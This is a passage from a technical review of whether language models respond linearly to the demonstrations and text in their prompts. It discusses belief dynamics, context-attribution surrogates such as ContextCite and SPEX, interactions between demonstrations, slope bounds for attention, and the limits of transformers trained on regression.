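The line is nearly right for one demonstration and impossible for three.

Trained models show the same S-shape. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make various statements, some of them typical of a narcissist or a psychopath. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier answers consistent with one such persona. As the number of earlier answers grew, the probability of an answer that fitted the persona rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. The study also included two models of similar size, from the Qwen and Gemma families.

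Bigelow and colleagues' formula for the log-odds after N demonstrations is b + γN^(1−α), where b is the model's initial leaning, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes later demonstrations count for less. If b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, the probability is 2% with no demonstrations, 12% with 4, 50% with 16 and 88% with 36. The first demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds, and the sixteenth adds only 0.13. With an extra term for changes to the model's internal state, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities on data left out of the fit. However, they fitted the formula to averages over many questions, whereas the local linear assumption concerns one query at a time.

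Assuming equal steps is also a simplification because texts differ in how much evidence they provide. *Stories in Space* (2026), a study of how models' beliefs change as they read free-form text, reports that these differences are enormous, but still finds that the beliefs follow smooth paths.

### The choice of output scale

The obvious reply is that this curve comes from the probability scale. In the two-concept example, the log-odds after n demonstrations are exactly n, so a linear prediction stays exact however many demonstrations are added. Zhang and colleagues estimated logits, so an S-shaped probability curve is no objection to their method. It is more of a problem for Tang and colleagues, who modelled the probability itself as linear in their features.

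Bigelow and colleagues' log-odds show diminishing returns, so they aren't linear in the number of demonstrations, but the local linear assumption can still hold among prompts of the same length. Their model adds up the evidence from the labels, then multiplies the total by N^(−α), where N is the number of demonstrations. If N is fixed, this multiplier is constant, so changing one label from a match to a mismatch lowers the log-odds by the same amount whatever the other labels are. The experiments didn't test this, because every label in the prompts matched the persona.

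Bigelow and colleagues tested a different kind of linear change by adding multiples of a fixed vector to one layer's internal state, a technique called activation steering. Within a limited range, the log-odds rose roughly in proportion to the multiple, and this effect added to that of the demonstrations. Outside that range, this pattern no longer held, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The proportional rise is evidence that the output can be locally linear in an internal vector that represents the task, at least along one direction. It doesn't show that this vector is a linear function of the prompt's embeddings.

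Using log-odds also fails to straighten the curve in some cases. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which studies how models infer the structure of a graph from their prompts, fits a similar curve to accuracy but lets it start above zero and level off below 100%. If accuracy can only range from 10% to 90%, it rises from 50% to 80% to 89% as the log-odds of the right concept rise from 0 to 2 to 4. The log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1.42 in the first step but only 0.63 in the second, although both steps add equally strong evidence.

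With three or more concepts, the choice of log-odds also matters. Suppose three concepts are equally likely, each with its own answer, and the demonstrations are evidence only against the second. The log-odds between the first two answers rise in proportion to the evidence, but the logit of the first answer against all the others rises from −0.69 and never exceeds 0, because the third concept remains as likely as the first.

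### The same curve in the mixture of regressions

The mixture-of-regressions model that Somerstep and colleagues used as a linear theory has the same nonlinearity. In the earlier case with two concepts, β₁ = (1, 0) and β₂ = (0, 1), the query (3, 1) has the answer 3 under the first concept and 1 under the second. If w is the weight on the first concept, the average prediction is 1 + 2w. With a noise variance of 0.5, each demonstration with input (1, 0) and label 1 adds 1 to the log-odds of the first concept.

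The prediction is therefore 2 with no demonstrations, 2.46 with one, 2.91 with three and 2.99 with five. The tangent line at zero demonstrations rises by 0.5 per demonstration and reaches 3.5 after three, which is higher than the prediction under either concept.

Changing to log-odds helps here as well, but only partly. For a demonstration with input x and label y, the contribution to the log-odds is

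[(y − β₂·x)² − (y − β₁·x)²] / (2σ²).

Multiplying this out cancels the y² terms and leaves an expression that is linear in the label and quadratic in the input. So if the inputs stay fixed, the log-odds are exactly linear in all the labels together. If the inputs change too, the log-odds are linear only in summaries such as label times input and input times input. The output in this model is also a number, with no log-odds of its own. To recover w from the prediction, an analyst would have to know that the two concepts give 3 and 1. With more than two concepts, a single prediction isn't enough to recover all the weights.

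### Nonlinear functions learned from a prompt

Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, prove that even one softmax layer can learn nonlinear functions in context. In their setting, each input is one of K fixed vectors, called features, and a new function labels the inputs in each prompt. The function can be almost any whose value changes by at most L per unit of distance, provided it separates the features well enough. Examples include cosines, piecewise polynomials and small neural networks.

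The layer initially gives every demonstration the same weight. During training by gradient descent, the weight on demonstrations whose input equals the query rises quickly and then approaches 1, while the weight on the others falls toward 0. Li and colleagues prove that the squared error falls to the order of ε², for any chosen ε between 0 and 1, and calculate how many steps this takes. The trained layer is equally accurate on functions from the same class that were not used in training. The guarantee requires the number of features, K, to be at least on the order of 1/ε, and the number of demonstrations to be at least on the order of K³. For an ε of 0.1, that means roughly 10 features and 1,000 demonstrations, up to unknown constants.

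They also trained a transformer block with a feedforward network on cosine functions, using 4 features and 100 demonstrations per prompt. In one run, with L = 0.1, the error was close to zero after about 250 passes through the training data, and nearly all the attention had moved to the matching demonstrations.

The layer learns to look up an answer by finding the demonstrations with the same input as the query and averaging their labels. This works for any function, however curved. The theorem doesn't require the layer to estimate the function at inputs that don't appear in the demonstrations.

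Part of this behaviour is exactly linear, with coefficients that depend on the query. For a fixed query and fixed inputs, the prediction Σ sᵢyᵢ is linear in the labels. With 100 demonstrations spread evenly over 4 features, about 25 match the query, and each of their labels has a coefficient of about 0.04. These coefficients still give the right prediction if a different function, however nonlinear, relabels the same inputs.

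The linear approximation fails when whole demonstrations change. Suppose 12 of the 25 matching demonstrations are replaced with demonstrations of another feature, labelled by the same function. The correct answer to the query doesn't change, and the layer still gives it because 13 matching demonstrations remain. But a first-order estimate gives each of the 12 new labels a coefficient of 0.04, as if they still belonged to matching inputs. The gradient with respect to the inputs doesn't correct this, since a small move only shifts weight among labels that are all the same. The estimate therefore moves 48% of the way towards the other feature's label, while the true output hardly moves. A prediction of no change would have been correct for these replacements, but it would have failed when the function changed.

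## Whether the effects of separate examples add up

If the model's response is locally linear, each demonstration adds its own term to the output, so two demonstrations can't reinforce each other or make each other redundant.

Views differ on whether the effects of separate demonstrations add up. A single layer of linear attention sums one term per demonstration, and the gradient-based scores that Zhang and colleagues use to select demonstrations rely on such a sum. There are two reasons to expect interactions. Softmax attention weights share a denominator, so adding one demonstration changes the weights on the others. And if demonstrations work by revealing the task, a second one helps less once the first has made the task clear.

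Researchers usually test additivity by removing pieces of a prompt. If they replace each removed piece with filler of the same length, z is a linear function of a list of ones and zeros marking which pieces remain. The local linear assumption then implies that the output is also linear in this list, provided all the prompts lie in the region. But additivity does not imply local linearity. In linear attention, the effects of separate demonstrations add up, yet the output responds nonlinearly to changes within a demonstration. An interaction between pieces is therefore evidence against the assumption, but additivity only weakly supports it.

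### Predicting the effect of removals

In *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (2022), Chang and Jia fitted a linear surrogate for each test question to predict the model's output from the demonstrations in the prompt. They tested the surrogates on 5,000 new prompts, each with a combination of demonstrations not used in the fitting, and found that the predictions were accurate across tasks. In *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023), Nguyen and Wong found strong correlations between predicted and actual few-shot performance on held-out prompts.

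Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues extended the approach to any text in a prompt with *ContextCite*, which explains a given response in three steps.

1. Split the context into pieces, usually sentences, and remove each one with probability ½.
2. Run the model on what remains, with the same query, and record the logit of its original response.
3. Repeat this, typically 32 times, and fit the logits with LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets most weights to zero.

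The surrogate has the form w·v + b, where v is the list of ones and zeros. As in the assumption, with v in place of z, the weights w and the constant b stay the same whichever sentences are removed, but a new query requires a new fit. They also depend on the particular context and response, so they can't be used to predict what would happen if new sentences replaced the old ones.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and removing both changed the logit by close to the sum of their separate effects. LASSO can estimate the 98 weights from 32 runs, which is too few for ordinary regression, because the number of runs it needs grows roughly as k·log(d), where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total. Going from 100 sentences to 1,000 would require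 about 50% more runs if k stayed the same.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran their main evaluation with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about Wikipedia articles), HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarise). For new random removals, they added up the weights of the remaining sentences and compared the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the actual probabilities. With 32 runs, the surrogate matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. More runs improved it further. It also beat the alternatives in smaller tests on Llama-3-70B.

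The rank correlations were lower when the pieces were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a response may depend on many more words than sentences, or that words may depend more strongly on one another. Sentences can interact as well. In one of their examples, the "He" that begins a sentence refers to Charlie, but it refers to John if the sentence about Charlie is missing.

### Reading the weights from attention

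Fitting a surrogate with 32 extra runs for every response takes a lot of compute, so in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry predict the surrogate's weights instead. Each layer of a transformer contains several parallel attention operations, called heads. The attention from some heads is a better indicator than the attention from others of which text the model is using, so the method learns a coefficient for each head. To score a piece of text, it multiplies the attention each head gives the piece by that head's coefficient and adds up the results.

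Learning the coefficients took 64,000 runs of the model, with 32 removals for each of 2,000 examples. Scoring a new response then took less than half as long as a single run. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested the method on 400 examples from each of several datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model. The method performed about as well as separate surrogates fitted with many removals, even when the coefficients had been learned from a general set of instructions rather than the task at hand.

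This sets the query-dependent parameters to a fixed combination of attention weights, which are computed once with the whole prompt present. Golden also froze attention weights at one prompt, but his frozen system failed on nearby inputs. These scores, in contrast, predict the relative effects of removals. They may not predict the size of those effects, because the training procedure maximises only the correlation between predicted and actual logits.

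### Two demonstrations that work only together

Suppose a task could be doubling, squaring or adding 2. The demonstration 0 → 0 rules out adding 2, and −1 → 1 rules out doubling. A model can be certain that the answer to the query 3 is 9 only if the prompt contains both demonstrations. If we score certainty as 1 and anything else as 0, the score is 0 with neither demonstration, 0 with either one alone, and 1 with both.

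The best linear fit gives each demonstration a weight of 0.5, with a constant of −0.25. It predicts −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, each off by 0.25. The squared errors sum to 0.25 and the squared deviations of the outputs from their mean sum to 0.75, so the fit explains two thirds of the variance. The rank correlation is 0.82. Both numbers look fairly good, even though the fit gives each demonstration half the credit for an effect that requires both.

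The weights would be the same if the demonstrations contributed independently, or if either one were enough.

| | Both needed | Effects add | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Error on each subset | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Variance explained | 67% | 100% | 67% |

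We can distinguish these cases by taking the output with both demonstrations, subtracting the output with each one alone, and adding the output with neither. The result is 1 if both are needed, 0 if the effects add, and −1 if either is enough. Least squares on the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) is a case where either is enough, since it predicts 6 for the input 3 from either one or from both.

A linear fit gets worse as the group of interacting pieces grows. If the output requires all of k pieces, or if any one of k is enough, a linear fit to random removals of half the pieces explains only k/(2ᵏ − 1) of the variance, which is 43% for three pieces and 27% for four. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their surrogate to fail when many sentences contain the same information, which is the case where any one piece is enough. Such repetition is easy to find in long documents. *One Fact, Many Places*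 (2026) assembled 157 facts from visual documents, and 59 of them had copies elsewhere in the input, so an answer could survive when the original was masked. The facts were a selected set, so the proportion may not be typical.

Another approach is to measure the effect of removing each piece of the prompt on its own. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, showed how to estimate all these effects with a number of model evaluations that doesn't grow with the prompt's length. Their method uses higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion as well as the slope, and its guarantee requires these terms to shrink quickly enough. They tried it on Llama-3.2-1B. But even the exact effects of single removals don't add up when pieces interact. For example, if the output depends on having both of two demonstrations, removing either one might lower it by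 1. The two effects then sum to 2, but removing both demonstrations also lowers the output by only 1.

### How much language models' responses depend on interactions

Kang, Butler and colleagues measured how much a linear surrogate misses. Their method, *SPEX* (2025), searches for the small number of groups of words or sentences that matter most and fits a coefficient to each group. One test used 100 HotpotQA questions and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They replaced random sentences with placeholders, recorded the average log-probability per token of the model's original answer, and tested each fit on 10,000 new replacement patterns per question. The table gives the share of variance each fit explained, and its linear result is the better of two linear fits.

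| Sentences in the context | Linear | With pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.53 | not computed | 0.63 |

For the shortest contexts, the linear fit left more than half of the variance unexplained, and most of that unexplained variance came from interactions. The gap between the linear fit and SPEX was smaller for long contexts, where even SPEX failed to explain more than a third of the variance.

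This is compatible with the good results for ContextCite on the same dataset. A linear fit that explains 53% of the variance has a correlation of about 0.73 with the true outputs, which is enough to rank removals fairly well. The two studies also used different output scales. Suppose two sentences each add 4 to a logit that starts at −2. The logit is −2 with neither sentence, 2 with either one and 6 with both, so the effects add exactly. The corresponding log-probabilities are −2.13, −0.13 and −0.002, so on that scale the second sentence seems almost redundant. Some of the interactions that Kang and colleagues found may come from this flattening of the log-probability as the probability approaches 1. They also chose datasets that require a model to combine information, so their results probably overstate the amount of interaction in an average prompt.

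In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fitted surrogates to increasing numbers of masked prompts. The linear surrogate stopped improving, while one that included interactions kept improving. They also found that the largest interactions usually involve parts of the prompt that have large effects in smaller groups. The two-demonstration case has this structure, since the linear fit gives both demonstrations substantial weights even though neither works alone. This may be why linear surrogates are better at finding the important parts of a prompt than at predicting what happens when those parts are removed. Even so, Butler and colleagues found that taking interactions into account identified parts with more influence.

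Changing the output scale removes some interactions and leaves others. In *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026), questions required two passages, and a model that judges whether a text supports an answer gave an average probability of 0.103 to one passage alone and 0.560 to the pair. The passages appear to interact strongly in probability, but their effects could simply add in log-odds, where the second passage adds about 2.4 and the first would add about the same if the probability with neither passage were 1%.

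*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a clearer case, a classifier trained on two invented words that determined the label only when they appeared together. Each word alone moved the log-odds by a median of 2.4, but both together moved them by about 17 more than the sum of their separate effects. A linear fit to these values would be off by 4.25 on each of the four subsets of the two words, yet still explain 77% of the variance. The classifier learned this rule in training rather than from its prompt, so the result shows that such interactions are possible, but not that they are common during in-context learning.

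Within one prompt, some interactions can also be positive and others negative. *When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026) tested every combination of five pieces of context for AI personalization. Two pairs improved the appropriateness of the output by 0.026 and 0.028 more than the sum of their separate effects, and another pair by 0.040 less. Positive and negative interactions can partly cancel in an average, which is another reason to test pairs directly.

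### Adding up demonstrations inside the model

Most of these measurements concern sentences or words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied demonstrations, but measured an internal vector instead of the final output. When a language model reads demonstrations of a task, certain attention heads produce a function vector, a direction that represents the task. Adding this vector to the model's internal state can make the model do the task without demonstrations.

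They used six Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and tasks such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. To find the relevant heads, they took prompts with shuffled answers and replaced one head's output at a time with its average over prompts with correct answers. They kept the heads whose replacement most increased the probability of the right answer. A prompt's function vector is the sum of these heads' outputs at the last token.

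To isolate one demonstration's contribution, they blocked the last token's attention to all the other demonstrations. They then approximated the full function vector as a weighted sum of these contributions. The weights could vary with a demonstration's position in the prompt but had to be the same for a whole batch of prompts, which makes the test harder than fitting each prompt separately.

For Gemma 2 2B, with 3 to 10 demonstrations, the weighted sums explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average. They also worked nearly as well as the true vectors when added to prompts without demonstrations. In a smaller test of two Gemma models on two tasks, with 20 demonstrations, they explained 69% to 90% of the variance.

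Much of this fit comes from what all demonstrations of a task have in common. When Wang and colleagues paired each function vector with contributions from a different prompt for the same task, the sums often still explained 70% to 80% of the variance. Using demonstrations from the matching prompt removes roughly half of the remaining error, which is evidence of additivity, but weaker evidence than the headline figure suggests.

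The sum of the demonstrations' contributions can be accurate even if the demonstrations don't have separate effects. In the intact model, each demonstration's tokens can attend to earlier demonstrations before the last token attends to those tokens. The fifth demonstration's contribution may therefore contain information from the first four, and replacing the first demonstration could change all five terms.

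Wang and colleagues tested this by blocking attention between demonstrations. The sums remained accurate, but the weights changed, especially when some demonstrations were ambiguous. In a past-tense task, "let → let" fits both changing the tense and copying the word, while "make → made" fits only changing the tense. The table gives the weights for five demonstrations in Gemma 2 2B.

| Demonstration | Attention between demonstrations blocked | Intact model |
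|---|---|---|
| 1 (ambiguous) | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2 (clear) | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 3 (ambiguous) | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 4 (clear) | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 5 (ambiguous) | 0.35 | −0.01 |

With attention blocked, the last demonstration had the largest weight, even though it was ambiguous. In the intact model, its weight fell to about zero, and the two clear demonstrations' share of the total rose from 46% to 77%. A demonstration's contribution therefore depends on what the others make clear, and the local linear assumption excludes this kind of interaction. The weights can still be constant across prompts with the same arrangement of clear and ambiguous demonstrations, as they were here, but swapping a clear demonstration for an ambiguous one would change the others' weights.

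These interactions mattered less in ordinary tasks. Attention between demonstrations can change which demonstrations the last token attends to and what information it takes from them. Wang and colleagues measured how much each change improved the function vector. At least one of the changes raised accuracy by 5 percentage points or more in 149 of 180 settings with ambiguous demonstrations, but in only 42 of 90 settings without them. Additivity is therefore a better approximation when every demonstration identifies the task by itself. Even then, it applies only to the function vector, and Wang and colleagues note that later layers may combine this vector with the rest of the prompt nonlinearly.

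## How large a change to the prompt the approximation tolerates

Replacing a single token, the smallest edit to a prompt, can move the prompt's embedding a long way. If token embeddings were equally long and at right angles, replacing one token in a 100-token prompt would move the prompt's embedding by 14% of its length. That is almost as far as the nearest prompts in Zhang and colleagues' accuracy test, which were 15% to 20% from the anchor.

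The slope at one prompt does not guarantee anything about the output at another. Suppose a single number z represents the prompt, only whole numbers correspond to real text, and the output is sin(2πz). The slope at every real prompt is about 6.28, so the first-order approximation predicts that a step of 1 will raise the output by about 6.28, but the output is 0 at every real prompt. Ruling out such cases requires a limit on how quickly the slope can change, but most published limits are on the slope itself.

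### Limits on the slope of self-attention

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that moving the softmax's input by some distance moves its output by at most half that distance. Self-attention has no such limit, because the same change in the weights moves the output further when the vectors they multiply are larger. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, (0, r) and (0, −r), which serve as their own keys and values, and the query vector is (1, 0). Both tokens match the query equally well, so the output is their average, (0, 0). Slightly increasing the first token's first entry shifts weight towards that token, and the output's second entry rises at a rate of r/2, which is 0.5 if r is 1 and 50 if r is 100.

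There is a limit to how fast the output can change with the input if the inputs stay within a bounded region, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025). Language models meet this condition because they normalise each token's vector before attention. But the limit can be very large. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) describe one bound as tight for attention without a mask. It grows with the square of the vectors' length and the square root of the number of tokens. For 3,000 token vectors with 3,072 entries each, normalised to a length of about 55, this bound is roughly 580,000 for one attention head, even if the weight matrices have norm 1.

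Yudin and colleagues derived a bound that also accounts for how the head distributes its attention. It includes the slope of the softmax at the current weights, which is at most w₁(1 − w₁ + w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the two largest weights. This limit is 0.5 if two tokens share the attention equally, 0.02 if one token has 99% and another has 1%, and 0.01 if 100 tokens share it equally. In the last two cases the weights barely respond to small changes, and a layer with nearly constant weights is nearly linear in its values. The new bound was tighter than earlier ones in tests on image models.

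A whole-token edit can easily move the softmax out of a region where it is nearly flat. When two tokens have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, their match scores differ by 4.6. An edit that closes this gap makes the weights equal, and the softmax is then 25 times as steep as it was before the edit.

A limit on the slope can't justify a linear approximation, because it guarantees a smaller error for reusing the anchor's output. If the slope never exceeds K, the output changes by at most K times the distance moved, so reusing the anchor's output is wrong by at most that amount. The first-order estimate of the change could be equally large in the opposite direction, so its error could be twice that.

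### Slopes compared across prompts

Measurements on real models are more informative than these bounds. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compared the Jacobians of a model's layers at different prompts. They wanted to steer models, for example away from toxic language, by adding a vector to the internal state at each layer. To choose these vectors, they treated each layer as a linear map. They averaged the last token's vector over a set of example prompts, computed each layer's Jacobian at that average, and reused the Jacobians for every new prompt. This requires each layer's Jacobian to be similar across prompts.

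Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored the similarity of every pair from 0 to 1. With unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but were lower in the middle. With prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, the scores were around 0.5 in the middle layers. They also report the same general pattern for Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B. When they mixed computer code with Japanese text or adversarial prompts, similarity was higher within each type than between types.

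The score is lenient because it compares only the few output directions in which each Jacobian is strongest, along with their relative strengths. It ignores the input directions that produce those outputs. For example, if one matrix copies the first entry of a vector into the first entry of its output, and another copies the second entry there instead, their score is 1, even though changing the vector's first entry affects only the first matrix's output. Doubling every entry of a Jacobian doesn't change the score either. Two prompts could therefore have very similar Jacobians by this measure and still give quite different first-order predictions.

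Errors can also build up from layer to layer, because each layer's linear approximation adds its own error to those carried forward from earlier layers. Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far the internal state can move from its reference path. The bound adds the starting deviation to the errors from every layer, with each term multiplied by the effect of the layers after it. As in the Taylor bound, a layer's own error is at most L/2 times the squared deviation at that layer, plus a term for the mismatch between the averaged path and one the model could follow.

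The total deviation depends mainly on whether each layer shrinks or amplifies the deviation it receives. If each layer passes on 80% of the deviation and adds 0.01, the total levels off at 0.05. It reaches 0.98 after 25 layers if each layer passes on 110% and adds the same amount. In the steering method, a controller measures the state at each layer and pushes it back towards the target, which helps keep deviations from growing. An ordinary model reading a changed prompt has no such controller, so the favourable result may not apply to it.

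The proof assumes that every layer is a smooth function and that the squared-deviation limit holds near the reference path. Skifstad and colleagues estimated L for each layer as the largest value in sampled runs, then checked the bound on ten runs. It held at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but other prompts could still exceed the sampled maximum. With Japanese and adversarial prompts, linearisation error increased and the bound became looser, though the steered model still stayed close to its reference.

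The steering was tested on eight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B, it reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12%. A simpler controller that aimed at the same kind of target without Jacobians reduced it to 0.66%. This suggests the reused Jacobians contain useful information about new prompts, but the evidence is mixed, because the simpler controller did better in a separate comparison with modest targets. Feedback can also correct for inaccurate linear maps, so good steering doesn't require very accurate ones.

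All these Jacobians describe the response to a change in the last token's internal vector, with the earlier tokens held fixed. The last token belongs to the query, but the local linear assumption concerns changes to the demonstrations. Replacing a demonstration changes many tokens, which affect the last token through attention at every layer. The study is therefore evidence that some slopes inside a model are fairly stable across prompts, but it doesn't measure how far the demonstrations can change before a linear estimate fails.

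### Boundary values in learned linear functions

Small transformers trained on regression show more clearly where linearity ends, because the right answer is known. The 2024 study *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* trained more than 30 of them, with 1 to 18 layers, on functions of the form ax + b. In one set of models, a, b and x all came from the range −5 to 5, so the largest possible function value in training was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. The largest of these models, when tested on 9x, followed the line until its predictions reached about 30 or −30, where they went flat. Further out, they became erratic. The study calls these limits boundary values. Training on a wider range moved these limits outwards but made the models less precise on small numbers.

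The study argues from this that the models don't compute a regression. Least squares recovers a and b exactly from two noise-free points, however large their values, so it has no boundary values. Far outside the training range, even averaging the labels of the three nearest demonstrations can do better than the transformers. With coefficients ten times as spread out as in training, averaging had a mean squared error of 4.0, compared with 73.5 for a 12-layer model. This average is exactly linear in the labels, so it scales up with them.

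In a follow-up study, *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained 12-layer models on coefficients and inputs between −1 and 1, then widened the range of the coefficients. The table gives mean squared errors for straight-line functions, with the expected error of always answering zero in the last column. Least squares would have no error in any row.

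| Range of coefficients | Standard model | Model trained without final normalisation | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (as in training) | 0.000009 | 0.000004 | 0.44 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 1.8 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 4.0 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 5.11 | 11.1 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 35.98 | 44.4 |

At twice the training range, the standard model's error is about 2% of the error from answering zero. It rises to 39% at five times the range and 61% at ten times. The models failed similarly on polynomials up to degree six and on a nonlinear task with ten-dimensional inputs.

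One reason the approximation can fail for large changes is that a standard transformer normalises its final vector just before computing its output. This limits the vector's length, and Naim and colleagues prove that the output is therefore bounded across all possible inputs. A bounded function can't be linear over an unlimited range unless it is constant. Language models such as Llama 3 also normalise their final vector, so their logits are bounded and the local linear assumption can hold only within a limited region. However, real prompts may never bring the logits close to their bounds.

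The models trained without normalisation failed at about the same point, so normalisation isn't the whole explanation. Naim and colleagues also tried dividing the labels in each prompt by their scale, then multiplying the prediction by the same scale. Surprisingly, this didn't fix the problem, even though the model then received labels of a familiar size.

Their most direct test of linearity kept the inputs and the query fixed and multiplied all the labels by the same factor. A predictor that is linear in the labels with no constant term, such as least squares, multiplies its prediction by the same factor. The transformers' predictions grew much more slowly than the labels, with or without final normalisation. A constant term b(q) is unlikely to explain this, because the models were almost exact within the training range, where the right constant is zero. The slow growth is evidence of curvature,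 because a linear response, however steep, would have grown in proportion to the labels.

The attention weights were a second possible cause of the loss of accuracy. As the query moved outside its training range, the first layer concentrated its attention on fewer tokens, eventually using the equivalent of only 1.8 on average. But flattening the attention didn't restore accuracy, even when the models were trained with flatter attention from the start. Models with linear attention also failed, so the softmax can't be solely responsible.

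Two later papers describe transformers that do carry out a recognisable regression method. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes the least-squares formula, using layer normalisation to do the division. Some small trained models with linear attention mainly used this method, though their outputs didn't match it exactly, and one run may not have used normalisation for the division. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a single layer of a softmax transformer and applies it repeatedly, which produces a model that learns to classify from its prompt. The paper leaves training all the layers together, as is usual, to future work. These results show that transformers can perform regression, but they don't explain the failures in the standard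 models.

The standard models' failures are also compatible with the findings of Garg and colleagues, whose transformer behaved much like least squares on prompts similar to its training data. A network can approximate a linear rule over the range it trained on and depart from that rule elsewhere. This range is easy to state for regression models but much harder to define for a model trained on text.

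### Order, format and wording

Language models' answers often change when someone reorders the demonstrations or rewords the prompt. This is compatible with a linear response, because a linear function can be arbitrarily sensitive if its coefficients are large enough. It can also depend on order, because the embedding lists tokens by position and each position has its own coefficients.

A response can be consistent with the local linear assumption even if reversing the order of two demonstrations turns a right answer into a wrong one. For demonstrations A and B of the same length, the assumption requires only that the logits of the right answer for the prompts AB and BA add up to the same total as those for AA and BB. Suppose the logit is 2 for AB and −1 for BA, so reversing the order makes the answer wrong. If the logits for AA and BB are 1.5 and −0.5, both totals are 1, as the assumption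 requires. If the totals differed, the response would be nonlinear.

The best recent measurements of order can't be used for this test. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranged each of ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders and measured accuracy on 500 test questions, using open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano. Reordering a fixed set gave an average standard deviation in accuracy of 1.97 percentage points, compared with 2.25 points for replacing the set and keeping the order fixed. Order mattered more than selection for GPT-5-nano (2.34 points against 1.98) but less for Gemma-3-27B (1.57 against 2.62).

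These similar effects don't require any curvature. Reordering the demonstrations changes the tokens at almost every position, as replacing them does, so the two changes may be similar in size in Zhang and colleagues' position-by-position embedding. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much the logits changed, because a small change can reverse many answers if the leading logits were nearly equal, and a large one may reverse none if they were far apart. Li and colleagues found that the best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than an average order on another, which also fits the linear form because its coefficients may differ for every query.

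*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* examines changes in wording and format that preserve a prompt's meaning. Under the first-order approximation, the change in an answer's log-probability is at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the two prompts' internal vectors. The study covered 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance rose from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient became smaller in later layers, but the product still increased. Part of the rise in distance may only reflect longer vectors in later layers, because the study didn't scale the distances by vector length.

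The study also found that how large an edit looks to a human reader does not reliably predict how far it moves the model's internal vectors. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors in one to three words moved the vectors further than formatting errors such as extra spaces, and replacing one to three words with synonyms moved them least. A typing error can split a word into different tokens, whereas a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Changes that put tokens out of alignment also moved the vectors further than replacing a single token did.

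Within each model family, models with a higher limit tended to be more sensitive to the choice of template. This is evidence that slopes and distances matter, but it doesn't show whether the response is curved. The study drops the second-order term, and its limit assumes that the prompt moves in the steepest direction. Detecting curvature would require using the gradient to predict each change in log-probability, including its sign, and comparing that prediction with the actual change.

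## Whether conclusions reached with a linear model hold without it

A linear model can misdescribe how a language model responds to its prompt and still lead to correct conclusions. One way to check the conclusions is to derive them again from a nonlinear model. Two groups have done this with their own work. Liu and colleagues replaced the linear probability model of Tang and colleagues, and Somerstep and colleagues replaced their mixture of linear regressions. Both original models were linear in a latent concept rather than in the prompt, so replacing them tests the local linear assumption only indirectly.

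### A general model of the answer's probability

In the linear theory, the probability of an answer is the dot product of a concept vector and the text's features. Liu and colleagues instead allow almost any family of distributions with K adjustable parameters, provided the log-probabilities vary smoothly with those parameters. Each task corresponds to one setting of the parameters, α, which the language model estimates from the demonstrations. The model then samples its answer to the query from the resulting distribution. The main special case Liu and colleagues consider is the exponential family, where the features appear inside an exponential, as in a softmax.

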